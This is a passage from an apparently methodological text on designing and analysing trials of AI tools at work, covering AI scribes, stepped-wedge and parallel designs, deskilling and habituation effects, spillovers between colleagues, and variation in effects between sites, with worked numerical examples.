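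The second result, the reduction in work outside work, isn't robust. When the researchers dropped the top 3% of daily observations, it shrank to 0.19 hours, about 11 minutes, and the interval reached zero. Afshar and Baumann attribute the outliers to the way they converted each day's record into an eight-hour workday. Under that conversion, half an hour of evening work after one hour of scheduled patients would count as four hours. The reduction in time on notes was still 0.34 hours when the researchers dropped the top 0.5% of observations. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) gives reductions of 21 minutes on notes and 30 minutes in work outside work, but doesn't mention the outliers. Only the figure for notes is safe to plan with.

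These are intention-to-treat effects. Clinicians wrote 38% of the trial's 71,487 notes with the scribe. They had access to it for about three quarters of the clinician-weeks, so they used it for roughly half the notes they wrote while they had it.

Saving 22 minutes a day may not be enough to explain the fall in burnout. Mass General Brigham's comparison of scribe users with non-users also found modest time savings, and its senior author made the same point about them. In interviews, ten of the Wisconsin clinicians mentioned paying more attention to patients and feeling less mental strain as well as saving time. Their accounts fit the survey results, but ten interviews can't show what caused the improvement.

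### Watching for changes the vendor doesn't announce

Abridge could change its software at any time without telling the researchers. Afshar and Baumann's slides note that nothing guaranteed the scribe worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2. In *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) describe the alarm system they built to address this. Every two weeks, it analyzed the latest month of data on time in notes, work outside work, and how often clinicians used the scribe. While some clinicians were still waiting for the scribe, the system calculated the change from the first two weeks of that month to the last two, and compared clinicians who had the scribe with those who didn't. A statistically significant difference would prompt the staff to look for a cause.

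The researchers tried the system on a real problem before the trial began, while 20 clinicians were testing the scribe. A simplified note template had dropped the automatic list of the visit's diagnoses, and diagnosis coding accuracy fell from 79% to 35%. It returned to 80% after the team redesigned the template and retrained the clinicians.

A manual review of 797 visits uncovered the template fault. In the four weeks around it, time in notes rose by 0.43 hours a day (interval −0.05 to 0.91) and use of the scribe fell by 6.8 percentage points (interval −18.5 to 4.8). Both intervals include zero, so neither change would have set off the alarm. The trial reported no drift in the software's performance, which is reassuring about large changes, but an alarm that could miss a template fault of this size could also miss a modest update.

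The system also lost its comparison group in week 13, when the last wave got access. After that, it could only compare clinicians with their own recent results, so it couldn't have separated the effect of a software update from that of a busy flu season.

### Stepped wedge or parallel trial

Critics of the stepped wedge prefer a parallel trial wherever one is possible. Both arms of a parallel trial run over the same dates, so the comparison needs no model of calendar time, and a wrong assumption about how the effect develops can't make a benefit look like harm. The control arm also lasts until the end, which matters for effects that take months to appear.

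Critics also object to the ethical argument for stepped wedges, that nobody should have to go without a beneficial tool. The argument assumes the tool is beneficial, which is what the trial is supposed to find out. In Kenya, for example, AI Consult improved the records without a clear reduction in treatment failures. A parallel trial can also promise its control arm the tool once the trial is over.

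The UCLA trial showed that a parallel design is feasible for AI scribes, though its results on exhaustion are weaker than Wisconsin's. On a scale from 0 to 4, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and by 0.23 with Nabla, and the interval for Nabla just includes zero. The trials tested different products and used slightly different scores, so the difference in results may not be due to the design.

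Defenders answer that the alternative is often no trial at all. UW Health had bought its licenses for clinical use whether or not the trial went ahead. It couldn't start everyone at once, and it had promised access to all the participants, so randomizing the order of an already staged rollout added little burden. Researchers in Brazil give similar reasons in the protocol for a true cluster trial, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, in which whole cities will switch from ordinary reading of X-rays to reading with AI. Every city eventually gets the software, which makes the trial easier to accept, and a phased start suits the logistics. They also expect greater statistical power, but whether a stepped wedge has more power than a parallel trial depends on the numbers, as the worked plan in a later section shows.

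Defenders of stepped-wedge trials have the better argument when an organization has already decided to buy the tool and can only introduce it in stages. When no one has bought it yet, a parallel trial is simpler and its result is easier to trust. An organization can compromise by leaving one group without the tool until the trial ends. In the two-group example, a third group without the assistant in period 3 would let researchers see that the update had raised the saving to 4 minutes.

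### Rollouts that nobody randomized

Most staggered rollouts are not randomized. Managers start with the clinics that ask first or the teams that seem ready, as when a company gave an AI assistant to its customer-support agents in stages (discussed in the next section). Researchers usually study such rollouts with difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect as the change in outcomes among adopters minus the change over the same period among those who haven't adopted yet.

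If writing time falls from 60 to 50 minutes in clinics that adopt a scribe and from 62 to 58 in clinics that don't, the estimated effect is −10 − (−4) = −6 minutes. This is correct only if, without the scribe, the adopting clinics' time would also have fallen by 4 minutes. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Choosing the adopting clinics by lottery makes it true on average, but in an ordinary rollout it may well be false. If the adopting clinics had a manager who was already cutting paperwork, and their time would have fallen by 7 minutes without the scribe, the scribe's real effect is only −3 minutes.

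The UCSF study of scribes and billing used this method. Wolfe and Welsh report that, among 1,565 physicians, those who adopted a scribe gained 0.80 more patient encounters a week than those who didn't. The scribes may well have made room for the extra visits, but the study design can't rule out that some physicians adopted scribes because they were about to take on more patients.

Staggered difference-in-differences has the same problem as the stepped wedge when effects change over time. The usual analysis, which fits one level for each group, one for each date and a single effect, is the same calculation that produced −0.5 above. Newer methods compare each group of adopters only with groups that haven't adopted yet. In the two-group example, they would use only period 2 and correctly estimate a saving of 1 minute for the first period of use. They could not estimate the effect for the second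 period of use, because no clinic would be left to compare with.

In *Emulating Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials to Evaluate Health Policies and Interventions*, Lu, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers studying a non-random rollout first write down the stepped-wedge trial they would have run, then explain how their data differ from it. One of their examples is the COVID-19 vaccination lotteries that 20 American states offered in 2021. The imagined trial randomizes the announcement dates and offers a single $1 million prize, but the states chose their dates through politics and offered different prizes. The researchers therefore have to decide which prizes count as the same treatment and find evidence that the trends were parallel.

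A study of AI scribes could do much the same. The researchers would have to state which products and versions count as a scribe, how physicians came to adopt one when they did, and whether physicians changed their behavior before the start date. A physician who knows she will get a scribe next month may stop improving her templates. Her notes would then take longer just before adoption, making the scribe look better than it is.

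## Effects that change as people keep using a tool

The exposure-time models in the previous section don't explain why an effect changes, or what happens to people who lose the tool after relying on it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate these questions. They wrote the definitions for a doctor or judge who makes the final decision with an algorithm's advice, but the definitions also suit a pupil with an AI tutor or a call-center worker with an AI assistant.

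### Four effects

On a given date in a trial, a clinician could have one of four histories:

- always: she has had the tool for every patient since the trial began, including today's
- never: she has not had it for any patient
- first: she gets it today for the first time
- removed: she had it for every earlier patient and loses it today

Each history has its own potential outcome for today's patient, such as Y(always). The four effects are differences between these outcomes, averaged over all clinicians in the trial.

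| Effect | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Global, G | Y(always) − Y(never) | The tool in constant use, against no tool at all |
| Immediate, I | Y(first) − Y(never) | The first use, against no tool at all |
| Habituation, H | Y(always) − Y(first) | Long use, against first use |
| Skilling, S | Y(removed) − Y(never) | Losing the tool after long use, against never having had it |

Adding I and H cancels Y(first), so G = I + H. A negative S, usually called deskilling, means that people do worse without the tool than if they had never had it.

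### A good tool with almost no lasting benefit

Suppose an assistant suggests a diagnosis for each patient and is right for 80 patients in 100. The table shows how many of those 100 patients an average clinician diagnoses correctly six months into a trial.

| Clinician's history | Of the 80 where the assistant is right | Of the 20 where it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66 | 14 | 80 |
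| First | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Always | 79 | 2 | 81 |
| Removed | 63 | 13 | 76 |

The immediate effect is +8, because a clinician new to the assistant takes its good advice and still catches most of its mistakes. After six months she accepts nearly everything it suggests, so the habituation effect is −7 and the global effect is +1. The skilling effect is −4.

Reporting only the global effect would make the assistant look nearly useless. The other effects show that it is useful and that the problem is how clinicians come to use it. For this pattern, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing the advice only for patients it is most likely to help. If effect I were negative and effect H positive, clinicians would need a simpler interface, or practice with the tool before using it on real patients.

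Researchers can't determine the cause from the signs of I and H. Clinicians who grew tired of the assistant and ignored it would also end up near 80. The two explanations differ in the column where the assistant is wrong, since clinicians who ignored it would still diagnose about 14 of those patients correctly. To make this comparison, researchers have to run the assistant silently in the control arm and record what it would have advised.

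Separating I from H also distinguishes growing experience with the assistant, which changes H, from a software update, which changes I. None of the models in the previous section's two-group example could make this distinction.

Wang and Baiocchi assume a tool that doesn't change and recommends one decision at a time. An LLM assistant may adapt to its user, and H then includes changes in both the assistant and the person.

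### Random start dates and random stop dates

Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double-wedge design randomizes both when people get a tool and when they lose it. One group always has the tool and another never does. A trial with three periods has six groups. The table divides 120 clinicians among them using Wang and Baiocchi's formula, which minimizes the worst-case total squared error across the four effects.

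| Group | Clinicians | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 22 | tool | tool | tool |
| Never | 27 | – | – | – |
| Start in period 2 | 19 | – | tool | tool |
| Start in period 3 | 22 | – | – | tool |
| Stop in period 2 | 14 | tool | – | – |
| Stop in period 3 | 16 | tool | tool | – |

Researchers estimate each effect in period 3 by comparing two randomized groups. For I, they compare clinicians who start in period 3 with those who never start, and for S, those who stop in period 3 with those who never start. The "never" group is the largest because the estimates of G, I and S all depend on it. The clinicians who stopped in period 2 could also show whether lost skill comes back.

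Only 49 of the 120 clinicians contribute to the estimate of G in period 3, so a trial with this design would need about two and a half times as many clinicians as a parallel trial to estimate that effect equally well.

This design is also inefficient for detecting deskilling alone. If clinicians' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a skilling effect of −4 points with 80% power would take about 590 clinicians. A two-arm trial that switched the tool off for the whole tool arm at the end, then compared the arms, would need about 200.

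Wang and Baiocchi recommend considering a parallel trial when there are few decision-makers, and the double wedge when there are many and a pilot suggests that behavior will change. Some staff may refuse to give up a tool they like, and if they differ from the rest, the estimate of S will be biased.

### Why randomizing each patient can mislead

Researchers often randomize individual patients instead of clusters, so that every clinician uses the tool for some patients and not for others. This avoids the loss of statistical precision that comes with clustering, but clinicians only partly form the habit of using the tool.

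In the diagnosis example, suppose that over-reliance and lost skill both grow in proportion to the share of patients for whom the clinician has had the assistant. After six months with the assistant for 50% of her patients, she diagnoses 88 − 3.5 = 84.5 of 100 assisted patients correctly and 80 − 2 = 78 of 100 unassisted ones. The trial would measure a benefit of 6.5, when the global effect is 1. Neither score is the one needed to calculate the global effect, because she relies on the assistant less than someone who always has it and does worse without it than someone who never had it.

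A trial can also underestimate a tool's long-run benefit. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people gradually learn when to trust the tool. If that learning would eventually add 20 points to their accuracy, a trial in which the tool assists half of all decisions misses 10 of those points, however long it runs.

Randomizing decisions can still be the better choice in a small trial, because the estimates vary less by chance. Wang and Baiocchi simulated a case where people increasingly defer to the tool without losing skill. When the habit raised the chance of following the tool's advice by up to 20 percentage points, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than randomizing decisions did once the trial had about 175 decision-makers. When the habit added only 5 points, the trial needed about 3,700. But a trial that randomizes decisions can't separate I, H and S without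 strong assumptions about how habits form.

Few trials examine these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026, and only 51 (19%) examined how the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the tool was removed. Three quarters took place in laboratories or used written cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions, which leaves little time for habits to form. An AI research tool searched for and screened the trials, and one researcher corrected the data it extracted, so the count is approximate.

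### The customer-support rollout

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the best-known studies of LLMs at work, followed customer-support workers for months. It covered 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021.

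The rollout was staggered but not randomized. Managers chose who got the assistant and when, limited by the budget and by having only two people to run all the training. Workers who eventually got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The company had randomized a pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers had no data on its control group.

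Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated, using difference-in-differences, that the assistant raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. Methods designed for effects that change over time gave similar results. The estimate rose to 0.55 when the researchers used the date on which a worker's team first got the assistant, to reduce the influence of managers' choices about individuals. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size is less certain.

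Most of the gain came in the first month. The gain grew slightly in the second month and then stayed level, which suggests a large immediate effect and a small positive habituation effect. Workers followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time. Those who followed the fewest at first, under 20%, raised their rate by more than half within five months. The most skilled workers also followed more suggestions, even though the assistant slightly lowered the quality of their chats, so some of the growing use may be over-reliance.

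The study also has indirect evidence on the skilling effect from outages, when the assistant failed for minutes or hours. The researchers compared chat times during outages with chat times before workers got the assistant. Workers who had used it for about a month were hardly faster during outages than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Only workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, as would be expected if they had learned from the suggestions.

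Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy. Workers finished chats 15–25% faster during outages and 10–15% faster when the assistant was working. This difference is more likely to come from customers bringing different problems during outages, or from outages affecting different workers, than from workers doing better without the assistant. The evidence suggests that workers learned from using the assistant rather than lost skill, but it covers only speed, because the researchers couldn't tell which individual chats had solved the customer's problem.

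### Practice and exams in a Turkish high school

The school experiment mentioned earlier points the other way. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned about 50 whole mathematics classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in total, to GPT Base (an open chatbot), GPT Tutor (which gave hints and withheld answers) or no AI. All the classes were in one school, so the trial had a single site.

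Each class had four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023. The teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practiced with the resources their trial arm allowed and took an exam without AI, books or notes. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Control average | Effect of GPT Base | Effect of GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the tool | 28.4 | +13.7 (3.1) | +36.1 (3.2) |
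| Exam, without it | 32.1 | −5.4 (2.2) | −0.4 (1.3) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam result is close to a skilling effect because it compares pupils who have just lost the tool with pupils who never had it. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores without improving exam scores, so higher practice scores did not show that pupils had learned more.

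Pupils mostly asked GPT Base for the answer, which suggests that they copied its solutions without working through them. GPT Base was right only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the harm, because Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that a mistake on a practice problem carried over to the matching exam problem. Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others, so a survey would have missed the harm.

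The experiment can't show whether people lose skills they already have, because the pupils were still learning the material and took the exam straight after practice. A nurse with twenty years' experience learned the job before using the tool and may not lose those skills.

### Randomized evidence from 2026

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized online experiments with 1,222 adults. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the control group.

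Part of that gap came from a flaw in the analysis. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were weak at fractions could reach three by asking GPT-5. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In a second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019). People in the AI group also skipped more problems, but that difference could easily be chance.

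Participants in the second experiment who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers did worst afterward, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. People chose how to use GPT-5, so this comparison isn't randomized. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. In that study, people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but slower solvers may have been more likely to ask.

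Other randomized experiments found that people performed better without AI after having used it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Students with AI scored higher on an unaided test straight afterward, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) found that some of the benefit of AI carried over to unaided questions about the task people had just done, with no sign of harm.

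These results may be consistent with each other. In the fraction experiments, AI did the work that the later test measured. Contractor and Reyes found that AI moved students' time from writing to reading and searching for information, and they tested students on the topic. If this explanation is right, the effect on skills depends on which part of the work the tool takes over. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) makes the related point that guarded assistance can prevent losses but has yet to leave people better off than having no AI.

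### Do experienced professionals lose skill?

All these experiments were short, and few of the participants were professionals doing their own jobs. The most discussed evidence on professionals is an observational study of colonoscopy, published in 2025 by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centers had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before and after its introduction.

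*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for this 6.0 percentage point fall is 1.6 to 10.5. It was calculated as if all 1,443 colonoscopies were unrelated, so it is too narrow if some doctors changed more than others.

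The study had no control group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published objections, including that the patients in the before and after periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. A real loss of skill should probably have reduced that number too.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

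| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI compared with before was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

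Everyone went through the three phases in the same order, so Pedersen and colleagues can't separate the effect of AI from ordinary changes over time. Less experienced doctors might have improved over those months anyway, which could hide a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A randomized trial of deskilling would compare doctors who lose the AI after some months with doctors who never had it. Detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22% would take about 810 colonoscopies per group if patients' results were independent. The Norwegian doctors' detection rates before AI ranged from 12% to 46%, which implies an intracluster correlation of roughly 0.04. With 50 colonoscopies per doctor, the design effect is about 3, so the trial would need about 48 doctors per group, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for each doctor's earlier detection rate.

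## Spillovers between people who have the tool and people who do not

A worker without an AI tool may do better or worse because a colleague has it, since colleagues share customers, advice and meetings. Statisticians call this interference, or spillover, and most of the calculations so far assume there is none. It differs from the settings error that briefly gave some Kenyan control officers the assistant, because it can happen even if nobody in the control arm ever opens the tool.

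Interference greatly increases the number of potential outcomes. A team of ten has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments, and a worker could in principle have a different outcome under each. Researchers usually assume partial interference, meaning that people affect only others at their own site. They often also assume that the number of colleagues with the tool matters, but not which colleagues have it. A worker's outcome is then Y(d, c), where d is 1 if she has the tool and 0 if she doesn't, and c is coverage, the share of people at her site who have it.

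### Four effects of one rollout

Each effect in the table is an average over people.

| Effect | Formula | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(1, c) − Y(0, c) | Having the tool or not, at the same coverage |
| Spillover on the untreated | Y(0, c) − Y(0, 0) | Lacking the tool at a site with coverage c, against a site where nobody has it |
| Total | Y(1, c) − Y(0, 0) | Having the tool at a site with coverage c, against a site where nobody has it |
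| Overall | c × Y(1, c) + (1 − c) × Y(0, c) − Y(0, 0) | Everyone at a site with coverage c, against a site where nobody has it |

The total effect is the direct effect plus the spillover. The overall effect is the spillover plus c times the direct effect.

Suppose ten salespeople share 200 leads a month, and one lead in four becomes a sale, so each person makes 5 sales. An AI assistant lets its users work through leads 50% faster but doesn't make customers more likely to buy. Everyone takes a new lead as soon as they finish one, until the leads run out. If five people have the assistant, they handle 24 leads each and make 6 sales, while the other five handle 16 and make 4.

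| People with the assistant | Sales each, with it | Sales each, without it | Direct | Spillover | Total | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 6.8 | 4.5 | +2.3 | −0.5 | +1.8 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 6 | 4 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 8 of 10 | 5.4 | 3.6 | +1.8 | −1.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 5 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A trial that gave the assistant to five people at random would find that they made 50% more sales than the others. Giving it to everyone would add no sales, though a manager might expect 20 extra a month from the trial's result. Each salesperson would still want the assistant, because anyone without it loses leads to colleagues who have it. The firm benefits only if it finds a use for the time saved, such as looking for more customers.

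The trial's estimate of +2 is correct for the average direct effect, but that is not the effect in question. *Two-Stage Randomized Experiments* (Imai, 2019) explains that the ordinary difference between two individually randomized arms is an unbiased estimate of the average direct effect. Repeating the trial in more teams would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.

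### When the control arm learns from the tool

Spillovers can also hide a real gain. Suppose ten support workers each solve 20 problems a day. Five of them get an assistant and paste its best answers into the team chat. Those five now solve 25 problems a day each, and their colleagues, who read the chat, solve 23 each. The direct effect is +2 (25 − 23), the spillover +3 (23 − 20), the total effect +5 (25 − 20) and the overall effect +4 (the new average of 24 − 20). If all ten had the assistant, each would solve 25.

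Suppose a license costs as much per day as 3 problems are worth. Ten licenses would bring 50 extra problems a day at a cost of 30, a net gain of 20, but a firm that knew only the direct effect would reject the assistant. Five licenses would bring 40 extra problems at a cost of 15, a net gain of 25. To find the best number of licenses, the firm needs to know how output changes with coverage.

### Randomizing coverage

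Planners who will give the tool either to everyone or to no one can randomize whole sites. Comparing sites with and without the tool estimates the effect of full coverage, which is 0 for the sales team and +5 for the support team, but not the effect of partial coverage.

A two-stage design, also called a randomized saturation design, measures spillovers between people who have the tool and people who do not. Researchers randomly assign each site a share of people who will get the tool, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then randomly choose who gets it within each site. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* credits Hudgens and Halloran (2008) with the foundational work on these trials, including estimators for the average effects when spillovers stay within groups.

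Researchers first average the outcomes at each site, separately for people with and without the tool. They then average these site means over all sites with the same coverage c, which gives Ȳ₁(c) and Ȳ₀(c).

- Direct effect: Ȳ₁(c) − Ȳ₀(c)
- Spillover on the untreated: Ȳ₀(c) − Ȳ₀(0)
- Total effect: Ȳ₁(c) − Ȳ₀(0)
- Overall effect: the mean of everyone at sites with coverage c, minus Ȳ₀(0)

The lottery within sites makes people with and without the tool comparable, and the lottery between sites makes those without it at half-covered sites comparable with people at sites where nobody has it.

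If the sales team's customers also buy from the firm's other offices, partial interference fails because effects can spread between offices. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) extends the approach to such cases and applies it to a social network. To use it, researchers need to know who is connected to whom, which is harder to establish than who works where.

### Job counseling in France

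*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012), the classic application to the labor market, tested intensive job counseling for young French graduates who had been out of work for some time. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas, then randomly assigned the areas in each group to coverage of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They assumed that areas didn't affect one another, since few young job seekers moved to find work.

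Their main regression pools all the areas with some counseling:

Y = α + δP + βZ + e

Y is 1 if a person has a stable job eight months later (a permanent contract or a fixed-term contract of at least six months). P is 1 in areas where some people were offered counseling, and Z is 1 for the people who were offered it. β is the direct effect of the offer, δ is the spillover onto people in those areas who were not offered it, and β + δ is the total effect.

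Among the 11,806 people who were not working at the start, the direct effect was +2.5 percentage points and the spillover was −2.1 points. The total effect was therefore 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Simply comparing everyone offered counseling with everyone not offered it gave +1.5 points. If the spillover were the same at every coverage, as the regression assumes, the overall effect at 50% coverage would be −2.1 + 0.5 × 2.5, or about −0.9 points, which is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

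The evidence for displacement is moderate. The spillover estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and it came from men. The researchers did not expect this difference between men and women and could not fully explain it. But the spillovers were largest in weak job markets, where their economic model had predicted the most competition for a limited number of jobs.

About 43% of the unemployed people offered counseling took it up, so the complier calculation gives a direct effect of 2.5 / 0.43 = 5.8 points for those who used it. Subtracting the spillover of 2.1 points leaves a total effect of 3.7 points for users. Crépon and colleagues show that this subtraction is valid only if people who would take up the offer lose as much from their neighbors' counseling as people who wouldn't.

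### The price in sites

Even with 235 areas, Crépon and colleagues could not distinguish the effects of different coverage levels. Low uptake was one reason. Another was that eligible graduates made up on average only 19% of the young job seekers they competed with, so raising coverage from 25% to 75% changed the treated share of the market by only 9.5 points. An AI trial that randomizes only volunteers would have the same problem. If a fifth of the staff volunteer, giving all of them the tool brings the site to only 20% coverage.

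Spillovers are also harder to estimate than direct effects. People with and without the tool at one site share its management and customers, so the site's own level cancels out of the direct effect. The spillover compares different sites, and those differences stay in. With J sites at each coverage, m people per site, and site differences that affect both groups equally, the variances are

direct: (σ²/J) × (1 − ρ) × [1/(cm) + 1/((1 − c)m)]

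spillover: (σ²/J) × {2ρ + (1 − ρ) × [1/((1 − c)m) + 1/m]}

Suppose each site has 100 people, ρ is 0.05 and coverage is 50%. Detecting a direct effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 8 half-covered sites. Detecting a spillover of the same size takes about 26 half-covered sites and 26 without the tool. If the spillover is half as large, the trial needs about 101 of each, and adding more people per site could reduce that only to about 79 of each. Each additional coverage level in the trial needs its own set of sites.

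Better designs can reduce the sample needed to measure spillovers. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) revisits a cash-transfer trial that assigned groups of villages to one-third or two-thirds coverage. The proposed design and analysis raised the effective sample size for spillovers by 100–250%, while limiting the loss of precision on the direct effect. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) offers a test that stays valid in small samples. It checks whether any untreated person does worse as coverage rises, as happens to the salespeople without the assistant.

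### What AI trials have measured in teams

The most direct evidence on networks comes from a European technology services firm. In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026) describe a three-month trial with 316 employees in 42 teams. The treatment group received an assistant with access to the company's own knowledge, and the control group worked as usual. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, another version of the study, reports that the researchers randomized whole teams.

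HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* reports that employees with the assistant gained about 7.8 collaboration ties on average, compared with 1.1 in the control group, and 5.2 knowledge-sharing ties, compared with 0.8. Technical specialists gained more than sales staff as sources of knowledge, while sales staff gained more in output, with about 3.6 extra projects each.

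Interference is almost unavoidable when the outcome is a tie between colleagues, because each tie counts for both people. When someone with the assistant starts working with a control colleague, both gain a connection, which narrows the gap between the arms. If employees with the assistant drop control colleagues in favor of each other, the gap widens. As with the sales leads, some of the extra projects might otherwise have gone to control staff. To settle either point, researchers would also need data from a similar firm, or an isolated part of this one, where nobody had the assistant.

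In a much larger trial, AI mainly changed work that people do alone. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, randomly gave half of 7,137 workers in 66 firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Access cut time on email by 1.3 hours a week but did not significantly change time in meetings. Few of these workers' close colleagues had Copilot, so the trial can't show whether meetings would change if whole teams had it. Results were similar for workers with more colleagues who had Copilot, but the researchers did not randomize how many such colleagues each person had.

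Several experiments randomized pairs of workers. *The Cybernetic Teammate* tested 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, working alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (De Stefano and Oseguera, 2026) registered a similar trial with 330 freelancers, which will also record how often people consult teammates and a supervisor. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a trial with 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc., everyone had Copilot and the arms differed in how they used it. These designs can show how AI changes teamwork, but no pair had one partner with the tool and one without.

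No randomized trial of an LLM assistant from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the share of people with access across real teams or sites. The closest study, *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), was a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned 122 teams of three to five people to have no AI, one ChatGPT access point for the whole team, or one for each member. Sharing an access point is different from having only one colleague with the tool.

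The Kenyan trial may have run a version of the missing experiment by accident. If the researchers ignored clinics when they randomized officers, the share of officers with AI Consult varied by chance from clinic to clinic. They could then check whether control officers wrote better records in clinics where more of their colleagues had the tool. With only 16 clinics, and probably none where nobody had it, this comparison would detect only large spillovers.

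### Randomizing the customers

When workers compete for customers, researchers can avoid part of the problem by randomizing the customers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, with or without help from an AI chatbot. An agent who works faster can't take customers from the other arm, because they have already been assigned. In the example of the 200 leads, such a trial would find that one lead in four becomes a sale in both arms and correctly estimate no gain in sales per lead. It would not capture the effect of agents learning from the tool and applying the lessons to customers in the control arm.

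Firms that have already run a randomized trial can compare its results with what happens after every worker gets the tool. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* registers a trial at a large technology firm that randomly gave sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and suggest what to say. After several quarters in 2024 and 2025, the firm gave the tools to everyone. If the sales staff with AI had mostly been taking leads from their colleagues, the firm's total sales would have risen much less after the rollout than the trial implied. A fall in demand at the same time could produce the same pattern, so this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the firm would have had if it had kept the tools from a few randomly chosen sales teams.

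## How much effects differ between sites, and why

Spillovers are one reason the same tool can help a lot at one site and very little at another. Effects also differ because sites vary in how much their staff use the tool, what they would use instead and who works there. A multi-site trial can estimate how much effects differ, but finding the causes is much harder.

### One average and one spread

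Suppose the hospital group runs a small randomized trial of its note-writing assistant in each of its twelve clinics. The usual model has two lines:

true effect at site s: θ_s = θ + v_s

estimated effect at site s: θ̂_s = θ_s + error

- θ is the mean of the true effects over all the sites the model describes, such as every clinic of this kind.
- v_s is how far site s lies from that mean. Statisticians usually assume that the v_s follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the between-site standard deviation.
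- The error is the luck of the draw within site s, and its size is that site's standard error, SE.

If the assistant saves 6 minutes a day on average and the standard deviation of the true saving across clinics (τ) is 3 minutes, about 95% of clinics have a true saving between 0 and 12 minutes. If τ were zero, the true saving would be 6 minutes at every clinic.

### Estimates vary more than the truth

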